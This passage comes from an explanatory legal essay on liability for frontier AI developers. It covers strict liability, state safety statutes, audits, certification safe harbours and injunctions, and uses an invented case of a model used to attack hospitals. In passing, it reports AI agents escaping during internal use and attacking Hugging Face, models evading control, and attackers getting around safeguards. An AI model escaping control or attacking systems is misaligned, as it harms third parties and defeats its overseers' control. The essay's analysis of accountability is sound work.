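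The ruling decided much less than the headlines suggested. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's messages, and she said only that she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis of this issue cursory in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The law professor Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this could offer "false hope" for the litigation as a whole. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026 with families in states including Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York, so no jury or appeal court will test the ruling. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's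 assets* (2026).

Conway's distinction would be hard to apply to the hospitals' case. If the model wrote the attack code, the developer could argue that the code is expression within the product. The hospitals would have a stronger argument if they pointed to missing identity checks or monitoring, which are features of the service and don't depend on what the model wrote.

Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman also relies on product-liability and failure-to-warn theories, according to the Mondaq article. The article says the suit, which is still at an early stage, could begin the next large wave of litigation against technology companies. The attorney general's pending request for outside oversight of new models goes far beyond the usual remedy for a defective product, which is compensation for someone already injured.

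In 2026 a California jury went further in a comparable dispute about social media, finding Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child and awarding millions of dollars. The companies argued that the First Amendment barred the claims, as did Section 230, a federal statute that protects websites from liability for other people's content. On 9 June the trial judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of the content. Meta has said it expects an appeal court to overturn the decision.

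The verdict is useful to plaintiffs suing AI companies because it separates design from content. Section 230 should also be a weaker defence for AI developers, because their models generate the text. But the verdict is not a precedent for strict liability, because a judge overseeing the coordinated California cases had rejected the strict product-liability claims in 2023 and let negligence claims continue.

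### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil's main argument is that courts applying negligence law examine too little of what a developer does. When a driver hits a pedestrian, a jury asks whether he was speeding or distracted, not whether his trip was worth the danger or whether he should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way and ignore whether the developer should have released such a capable model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent, but Weil's prediction about what courts will do seems plausible.

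Strict liability avoids that problem by leaving the calculation to the developer. After full testing, the hypothetical release still carries an expected harm of $120 million. A company that had to pay for all of that harm would launch only if it expected to earn more. No jury would need to estimate how likely the harm had been at the time of release, and the company would have a reason to look for precautions that no outsider had thought of. For this reason, Weil compares frontier development with blasting and keeping tigers in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for *Noema*.

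He would not make developers pay for every harm. His main concern is harm to third parties, and he distinguishes a model that misbehaves from a person who misuses one. He has worked on bills in Rhode Island and New York that would make a developer strictly liable when its model does something that would be a legal wrong if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor an intermediary intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it. This rule would not help the hospitals, because the customer who attacked them intended the harm.

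#### Damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil's most unusual proposal is to use punitive damages to address harms too large for any company to pay for. Courts sometimes award these damages, on top of compensation for the plaintiff's loss, to punish and deter. Under Weil's proposal, courts would award them after a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, and would base the amount on the size of the risk the developer had taken.

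The invented numbers show how this might work. With two weeks of tests, the expected harm is 1.0% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The company can pay at most $5 billion, so its own expected cost is $50 million and other people bear the remaining $150 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a minor incident that reveals the same danger, such as a brief intrusion into one hospital. The punitive award *D* that would close the gap is

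*D* = *U* / *q*

where *U* is the expected harm the company could not pay for and *q* is the chance of the minor incident. Here *D* is $150 million divided by 0.1, or $1.5 billion. If courts set awards in this way, the other four weeks of tests would save the company $80 million in expected costs, compared with $20 million if it were strictly liable only for actual harm. The tests cost $40 million, so it would now have a reason to run them.

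The method fails if minor warning incidents are rare. It works here only if *q* is at least 3%. If *q* were 1%, the award would have to be $15 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. A court would also have to estimate how close the incident had come to catastrophe, which would bring back the disputes over probability that strict liability was meant to avoid.

American law would also limit these awards. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so unless a legislature changed the rule, they would still have to examine the release decision. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards ten or more times the plaintiff's compensation would be constitutional. If the minor intrusion cost one hospital $10 million, a $1.5 billion award would be 150 times its loss. The court has let juries consider harm that a defendant's conduct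 could have caused, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred punitive damages that directly punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, who would include most of the people an averted catastrophe would have harmed.

### The model bills

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two model bills for state legislatures. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the stricter one, published in July. That bill would make frontier developers strictly liable when an AI model causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals can come from one event or from any 12-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and excludes users, startups and companies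 that only deploy a model.

The hospitals would have a strong claim under this bill, because the attack disrupted critical infrastructure. They would still have to show that the model caused the harm, but the length of the tests and the contents of the board's summary would no longer matter. If the same model had helped someone steal $50 million, the ordinary law would apply.

The institute describes catastrophic AI harm as the kind of risk the law "has always treated as abnormally dangerous". That overstates the precedents, given how courts have treated guns and how little they have said about software. The bill would change the law more than its summary suggests, which is a reason to seek that change from a legislature rather than a judge.

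The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would declare frontier models to be products and their developers manufacturers. This would end the dispute over software and services but keep the existing tests for defects. The bill also lists factors for the court to consider, including whether testing before release was "reasonable in scope, rigor, and independence" and whether the company kept records of decisions to release despite known risks. On the invented facts, the missing four weeks and the evaluator's objection would become central again, so the bill is much closer to negligence than its title implies. Following the state of the art would not by itself protect a developer whose model fell short on the listed factors.

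### Benefits, published weights and insurance

Ramakrishnan's argument about benefits to outsiders, made in defence of negligence, applies most strongly to strict liability. Suppose the fully tested release would bring users and others $300 million in benefits, of which the developer would collect $100 million. The release is worth making because its benefits exceed the $120 million in expected harm by $180 million. But a developer that had to pay for all of that harm would expect to lose $20 million and would hold the model back. The institute's bill reduces this problem by covering only catastrophes, so a developer wouldn't have to worry about every bad answer. The problem remains in this example because the $120 million comes entirely from a catastrophic risk.

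Publishing weights widens the mismatch between a developer's revenue and its liability. A developer may earn little or nothing from copies that other people run. Under the institute's stricter bill, it would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version for five years. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. It might also push developers into their customers' lines of business, he adds, presumably because they would rather use a model themselves than be liable for how someone else uses it. Supporters can reply that developers should worry most about releases nobody can reverse. But American courts may be unable in practice to reach developers abroad, so the rule could discourage domestic publication without removing dangerous models from the internet.

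Insurance is supposed to make strict liability affordable. It can also improve safety, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, because companies adopt better precautions in return for lower premiums. But insurers are becoming more reluctant to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* objects that wider strict liability would substantially raise the cost of compensating people through insurance.

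Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on the draft report of the Joint California Policy Working Group, point out that without liability, insurance probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks. A company has little reason to insure against harm it will never have to pay for.

The law professor Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, would impose liability without fault for physical injuries, partly because those risks are usually independent and insurable. One self-driving car's crash, for example, doesn't make another more likely. He would not extend the rule to losses from financial advice, which can hit many people at once. The hospital case is difficult to fit into this reasoning. Patients' injuries are physical, but a single weakness in a widely used model could expose thousands of networks in the same week, and an insurer can't spread the losses if the hospitals all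 claim at once.

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will work for all AI harms, and that courts and legislatures should use negligence, product liability, strict liability or specially written rules depending on the setting. This seems right for frontier models, which can injure a user in conversation, help a criminal attack a stranger, or escape during a test. But one release could fall under several rules, and a developer might not know which would apply until after the harm.

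### Proposals in Congress

Several members of the Trump administration support liability as an alternative to new regulation. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would be more effective than new rules. Legal experts told her that existing law may not be strong enough.

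Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act around 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. People who knowingly run an agent would be liable if it recklessly caused damage. The bill is narrower than the strict liability that Hawley's principle, "if you break it, you pay for it", suggests, because a court would still have to judge what the developer knew and how well it had prepared.

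Other senators have been discussing a general duty of care. Under their draft, the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. If the override also covered state liability rules, it could matter more to injured people than the new duty.

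The Senate proposal closest to strict liability is the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced in September 2025. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, lists four grounds on which people could sue a developer under the bill: it designed the model carelessly, failed to warn users adequately, broke an explicit promise, or sold a product that was already dangerous. A June 2026 copy of the bill's record still showed it in the Judiciary Committee.

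None of these proposals had become law by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported then that Congress had not passed a federal AI law and was out of session until after the November elections. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January.

States may act sooner. A New Jersey bill introduced on 5 October would make chatbot providers liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care. A committee advanced it on 19 October, but neither house had passed it when National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* described it. The bill would protect only users, so it would not help a hospital attacked by someone else's chatbot.

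### The European development-risk defence

The European Union has already classed software as a product in its new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable without fault if its product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Separate rules on disclosure and presumptions will make defects easier to prove.

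The manufacturer can escape liability through the development-risk defence. It must prove that no one could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while it remained under the manufacturer's control. Member states may exclude the defence under certain conditions, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the previous directive.

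The word "objective" makes this defence much harder to use than a plea of reasonable ignorance. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the manufacturer or its industry had it. If published research had already shown how to find a weakness, a frontier developer could not defend itself by saying that none of its rivals tested for it.

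Developers often know that a type of danger exists without being able to find each instance of it. An English case from 2001, *A v National Blood Authority*, shows why the defence may fail in that situation. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew that some blood was infected but could not test individual bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows attackers regularly get around safeguards could not excuse itself by showing that nobody had discovered the particular method used. The decision doesn't bind EU courts, and a court could instead focus on whether anyone could have found the specific flaw. The defence would be more useful for a kind of behaviour that no researcher had seen or predicted.

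The defence also depends on whether the developer still controls the model. A developer that offers a model through an API can still change it, so it has to take account of what researchers discover after launch. If safeguards turn out to weaken in long conversations, the defence might cover injuries that happened before anyone could have found this out, but not later ones. A developer that publishes weights may lose control of the model on the day of release. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that publishes a model as part of its business may not qualify.

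If the invented release happened in Europe after the new rules applied, injured patients could sue under the directive, but the hospitals could not, because it compensates only natural persons and does not cover property used exclusively for work. If the four missing weeks of tests would have revealed the defect, the developer would struggle to use the development-risk defence against the patients. A defect that an existing test can find is discoverable, even if the tests cost $40 million to run.

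## Statutory duties and outside audits as evidence of care

A statute can set out what a developer must do before it releases a model, which gives courts a more definite standard than "reasonable care" for judging the company's conduct. A legislature can forbid releases that carry an unreasonable risk, require the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, or require it to hire an outsider to check that it does. California, New York and Illinois now have frontier AI safety laws. None of them forbids unreasonably risky releases, although lawmakers in California and New York once voted for such a ban.

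### What the state laws require

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent its model from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm". The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Courts would have had to consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, how faithfully the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

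The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But she had signed on condition that the Act be amended, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended version of 27 March 2026 removed the ban. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, called the original duty to put safeguards in place "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mainly requires developers to describe and report.

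SB 53, the California statute that New York copied, lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover. They include the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards the developer will then apply, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. The developer must describe its approach to each subject and then follow it, but the statute sets no minimum amount of testing and no maximum level of risk. The invented developer, which promised six weeks of evaluations and ran two, would therefore not comply, while a company that promised two weeks and ran two would, even though both would know equally little about their models.

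Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act had similar requirements, but lawmakers removed them. Under the Illinois law, the auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs. Its report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, the developer's explanation for it, and the auditor's conflicts of interest, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The developer keeps the report for the life of the model plus five years and publishes only a summary, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts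 AI Safety Law* (2026).

An Illinois auditor would have recorded the hypothetical developer's missing four weeks, but possibly not until months after the release. The auditor also checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

| Law | Main duty affecting a release | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Private suits for breach |
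|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Take reasonable care; do not release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for later violations | None for people the model harmed |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish a framework and comply with it; report risk assessments at deployment | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | No express bar; employees can sue over retaliation |
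| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Publish a framework; report risk assessments at deployment | Attorney general, with oversight by a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Expressly barred |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with some duties from 2028) | Publish and follow a framework; have an independent audit every year | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Expressly barred |

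The penalties are small compared with the cost of testing. The hypothetical developer saved $40 million by skipping four weeks of evaluations. If California's attorney general sued over that breach of its framework, the developer would pay at most $1 million, unless the court counted each missing test as a separate violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have exceeded $40 million if the computing power used to train the model cost more than $400 million, but only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the current laws, a developer has more reason to worry about how a breach would affect a claim for damages than about the penalty.

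The current laws may also not cover the hypothetical attack. SB 1047's definition of critical harm expressly included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions. California and New York now regulate "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. As Cooley explains, the model must also have given expert-level help with certain weapons, committed specified crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The attack on the hospitals would probably qualify as that type of harm if the customer told an AI agent to carry it out and then left it running, but it might not if he directed each step himself, whatever the damage.

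### When a company breaks a safety statute

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court can treat the breach of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care. The plaintiff must belong to the group the statute protects and must have suffered the type of harm it aims to prevent. In *Gorris v Scott*, an English case from 1874, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens a statute required. Their owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals. A developer could make the same argument against the hospitals if the customer had directed the attack himself, since his attack might fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

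The three states also give a breach different weight. New York courts generally treat an unexcused breach of a state safety statute as negligence in itself. Illinois courts treat it as initial evidence of negligence, which the defendant can answer by showing that it acted reasonably. In California, a breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. To rebut it, the hypothetical developer would have to explain why a company that wanted to follow a six-week testing plan would stop after two weeks.

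Judges have a good reason not to apply negligence per se to a framework, however. The doctrine makes sense when a legislature has decided what care requires, such as lights on vehicles at night. California's legislature let developers decide how long to test, so this developer chose six weeks and another could lawfully have chosen two. A court could instead treat the breach as evidence of negligence, as it would a breach of a company's other internal rules, and ask whether the missing tests mattered.

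The abandoned bans on unreasonable risk would have given the hospitals little extra help. To prove that the developer had broken such a ban, the hospitals would have had to prove that the risk was unreasonable, which is much the same as proving negligence. The bans' main advantage was that the attorney general could have enforced them.

New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits under their laws, while California's SB 53 has no comparable clause, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The bar prevents a hospital from suing for a violation of New York's RAISE Act itself, but the hospital can still sue for negligence and cite the violation as evidence. Some judges refuse to treat a violation as negligence in itself (negligence per se) where a legislature has barred private suits, because that would give the plaintiff indirectly what the legislature withheld. Even with negligence per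 se, the hospital would still have to prove causation.

### When a company complies

Most courts treat compliance with a statute as evidence of care, but a jury can still find that the defendant wasn't careful enough, because legislatures tend to set minimum requirements and a careful company sometimes has to do more. This approach suits SB 53 particularly well because developers write the frameworks they must follow. If following a framework were a complete defence, the easiest way for a developer to escape liability would be to write a weak one.

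Compliance is a complete defence only if a legislature makes it one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued under state law after a balloon catheter burst in his artery. The US Supreme Court held that a federal statute barred his claims because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device through its most rigorous procedure. The court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. Frontier models don't need approval from a state government before release, so the case for giving their developers the same protection is much weaker.

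California considered a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for developers who obtained a certificate. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care until the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would protect the developer more than ordinary evidence of care would, but less than a complete defence.

### How SB 813 lost its presumption

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025) summarises that year's draft, which would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer had exercised reasonable care. The certificate had to be in force when the injury happened, so a developer whose certifier withdrew it after release would have lost protection against claims over later injuries.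 The bill stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025.

The presumption might have changed less than it appeared to, because an injured person already has to prove negligence. It would have mattered most to plaintiffs who relied on inference, for example by arguing that a model behaved so badly that someone must have been careless. A certificate could have cancelled that inference, and they would then have needed direct evidence. The hospitals in the invented case have such evidence in the six-week framework and the evaluator's written objection. A family that knew only what a chatbot had said might have lost before trial.

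McNerney revived the bill in 2026 without the presumption. The June draft proposed a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and a more demanding one for developers that wanted to show they exceeded it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not have enough expertise for every use of AI. On 1 July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee published amendments that included a new provision that, in a lawsuit claiming an AI model had caused harm, an audit under one of the bill's standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

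The version Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 kept that sentence but dropped the commission and its two sets of standards. Instead, California's Government Operations Agency will designate qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", though developers don't have to hire one.

### What an audit now proves in court

Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit counts only as evidence. It creates no presumption, doesn't shift the burden of proof, and doesn't limit damages. Judges would probably have admitted a competent audit anyway, so the clause mainly stops parties from arguing that an audit is irrelevant or that it settles the case.

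A law-firm article on Mondaq (2026) says an audit "can help mitigate legal liability", although it also calls the clause's exact meaning unclear. A good audit might help by persuading a jury. But the clause refers to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the auditor found, so a plaintiff can use the audit too. If an auditor had told the invented developer that four weeks of tests were missing and the company had released the model anyway, the audit would be some of the hospitals' best evidence. An audit that the company passed six months earlier would help it very little, because the auditor could not have examined the later decision to release the model.

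The clause covers only audits that follow "a standard identified under this chapter". No audit could meet that condition in 2026, since the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. After that, lawyers may still dispute what counts as an identified standard. The agency must consider existing standards when it develops the criteria for designating auditors as verification organisations, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. But the final text no longer requires anyone to write a safety standard for models.

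SB 813 also says that it doesn't create liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard. This should stop plaintiffs from using negligence per se against a developer that failed to meet a standard. They could still argue that a careful developer would have met it, just as they can with a voluntary standard that the industry follows.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, regulates the auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, which has no provision on an audit's effect in court. From 2029, only registered auditors may check the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California's AI laws. They may not audit their own work or have a financial interest likely to impair their judgment, though a reasonable fee is allowed. Their reports must describe whether the company followed its own safety standards, as far as the audit covered them, and what the auditor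 could not examine. Both details would be useful at trial because a jury could see whether a favourable report had covered the tests in dispute. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general.

On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. According to the same Mondaq article, it requires the agency to publish its requirements for verification organisations by 1 May 2027, eight months before the statutory deadline, and to open the auditors' registry during 2027 instead of 2029. The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stationing verifiers inside frontier developers, having them check safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models. An auditor inside the company could have reported the shortened tests before the launch, whereas an annual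 visit might miss them. But the order changes only what state agencies do and when. Courts will still apply the clause in SB 813, and making audits compulsory would require a new law.

### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

The policy analyst Dean Ball would give certified developers far more protection. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that earned a certificate would get a safe harbour, a statutory shield against all tort claims for harm that customers or others caused by misusing their models. The shield would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball wrote the proposal while a fellow at Fathom, which later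 sponsored SB 813.

Ball mainly argues that AI will become a basic technology like electricity or the telephone. Nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraud committed on its lines. Since people can use intelligence for almost anything, Ball doubts that courts could identify any misuse that a developer should not have foreseen. He also objects that under bills like SB 1047, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. He cites estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims.

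The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a model can write a fraudster's words, not just carry them, and developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests. Ball points out that companies with this kind of protection are often among the most heavily regulated in America. That supports his idea that developers should have to earn protection, but it makes the quality of the certifiers crucial.

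If the invented developer had a certificate, the hospitals would have to prove gross negligence, recklessness or deceit. The skipped tests would have cost $40 million and prevented an expected $80 million of harm. Skipping them looks careless, but a judge might not call it close to indifference, even though the evaluator objected. In that case, the hospitals could sue only the customer, who almost certainly couldn't pay. Ball also offers a milder version in which the full shield applies only up to a fixed amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above that amount, the developer would get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The hospitals' $20 billion claim could then go ahead.

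Ball's proposal would shield developers from liability only when others misuse their models. Developers would remain liable when a model escapes during internal use, so the proposal would not have protected OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

#### Who pays the auditor

Ball doesn't specify who would pay the certifiers, but he expects them to compete for developers partly on cost, which implies that developers would pay. SB 813 lets verification organisations charge the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying more for a pass, but auditors still have reason to fear that a developer that fails an audit will hire someone else next year. There are so few frontier developers that losing one could ruin a small auditing firm. Auditors may also hope to work for the companies they audit. An early draft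 of AB 1405 barred them from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, but the final law bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there while taking part in the audit.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors strongly affects what they report. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a 2013 paper, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied auditors who were instead assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and subject to repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement for AI evaluators, in which governments would fund them or arrange for developers to pay into a shared pool. Spot checks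 might catch fewer errors in AI evaluations, which are harder to repeat than smoke measurements, but the argument that an auditor's income shouldn't depend on the client's choice is just as strong.

#### Competition on leniency

Developers that can choose their certifier have a reason to choose a lax one. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lax certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. Developers would therefore avoid such a certifier, because a disaster caused by another of its clients could end their own protection.

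The threat to revoke a certifier's licence might not be credible. If most of the industry used one certifier, revoking its licence would expose companies that had done nothing wrong, so the commission would face great pressure not to revoke it. Developers would also struggle to judge how well a certifier was supervising their rivals, since the certifier would keep much of what it learned confidential. And unless the revocation applied to past harm, it would not help the people whose injuries had prompted it.

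The threat of losing its certificate may also be too weak to make a single developer run every test. Suppose the hypothetical developer would be certain to lose in court after a disaster if it had no certificate. Its expected liability after two weeks of tests would be $50 million, because it can pay no more than $5 billion. Skipping the other four weeks would save $40 million. If only this release mattered, the company would run the remaining tests only if its certifier were more than 80% likely to notice the omission and withdraw the certificate before the attack. An annual audit could easily come too late. The threshold would be lower if the company also stood to lose protection for its other models, or customers who cared about the certificate. Ball thinks the effect on a developer's reputation could matter more than an ordinary fine.

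#### When certified practice is out of date

A certificate records that a developer met a standard on a particular date. Researchers may publish a new way around models' safeguards a month later, and developers often update their models between annual audits. Under ordinary negligence law, a court can find that a whole industry has been too slow to adopt a precaution, as Judge Hand did with tugboat radios. Ball's safe harbour would remove that power unless the delay amounted to gross negligence, so a developer that met an outdated standard would have little legal reason to do better.

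Ball expects competing private bodies, helped by AI tools, to update their standards faster than a government agency, and they may well be faster than a legislature. But a certifier has little reason to demand expensive new tests if its clients are satisfied with last year's, and a rival that demanded them would probably lose business. SB 813 handles this problem better because an audit is never conclusive, so the hospitals could show that the standard had missed a danger other researchers already knew about. A legislature that wanted to offer more protection could make that protection expire whenever a developer released a new model or learned of a serious weakness the audit had not covered.

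## Review before harm: regulators, and courts that review them

Negligence suits and product claims usually reach a court after somebody has been hurt. A person who fears that a release will cause harm can instead ask a court for an injunction, an order that forbids or requires certain conduct, or hope that a regulator steps in. Private plaintiffs in the United States rarely obtain an injunction, and no federal agency has a general power to approve AI models. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has had the power to restrict AI models since 2 August 2026.

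### Who can sue to stop a release

In 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns on AI safety, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company had comprehensive safety measures. The judge dismissed the case because Hunt lacked standing to sue. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete personal injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it.

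In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Hawaii said Hunt had alleged only that AI "could" disrupt jobs and "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture, but the Supreme Court requires a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". Hunt also faced the same risks as every other resident, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI would have left other companies free to offer comparable models in Hawaii. The judge let Hunt amend his complaint, and Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) reported in October that OpenAI was raising the same objections again.

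Hunt relied on *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), in which the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, although nobody knew how much new rules would reduce warming. The Hawaii judge answered that Congress had authorised that type of challenge. Congress could authorise similar challenges over AI releases, but plaintiffs would still need a concrete injury.

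A larger feared harm does not make standing easier to prove. Walter Wagner sued the US government because he thought the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), an unpublished decision that does not bind later courts, the Ninth Circuit held that "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. The court added that the US government did not control the collider, so an order against the government would not have stopped the experiments.

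#### A one per cent risk

Suppose someone leaks the hypothetical developer's plans a week before the release and a hospital sues. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm instead of requiring that the harm be certainly impending, but the hospital's risk is tiny. If the attack has a 1.0% chance of happening and would hit 60 of 6,000 hospitals, each hospital has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit.

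An association that sues for its members can sometimes add up small risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on methyl bromide, a fumigant that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, and the group had about half a million members. If those risks were independent, the chance that at least one member would develop cancer was

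1 − (1 − 1/200,000)^500,000 ≈ 92%

The same method does not work for the hospitals because their risks are not independent. One attack would hit many of them together, and without an attack none would be hurt. Even an association of all 6,000 hospitals would therefore face only a 1.0% chance that any member would be hurt.

The Supreme Court may also have made statistical arguments for standing harder to make in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), a case about the use of national forests. Mank (2011) builds on his earlier argument that the decision rejected standing based on probability, and that courts should ask whether there is a "realistic threat" of harm. That test might help the hospitals if a judge considered how severe the harm would be, but a judge could also find a 1.0% chance unrealistic.

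State courts set their own rules on who can sue. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its mission. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 2024, when doctors' groups tried to challenge the approval of an abortion drug. A nonprofit's lawsuit may therefore get further in a California court than Hunt's did in a federal one.

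### Injunctions against unlikely disasters

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts that people can sue to prevent an AI catastrophe. Even a plaintiff with standing has to justify an injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over whether naval sonar would harm whales, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The plaintiff must also be likely to win at trial, and the judge weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest.

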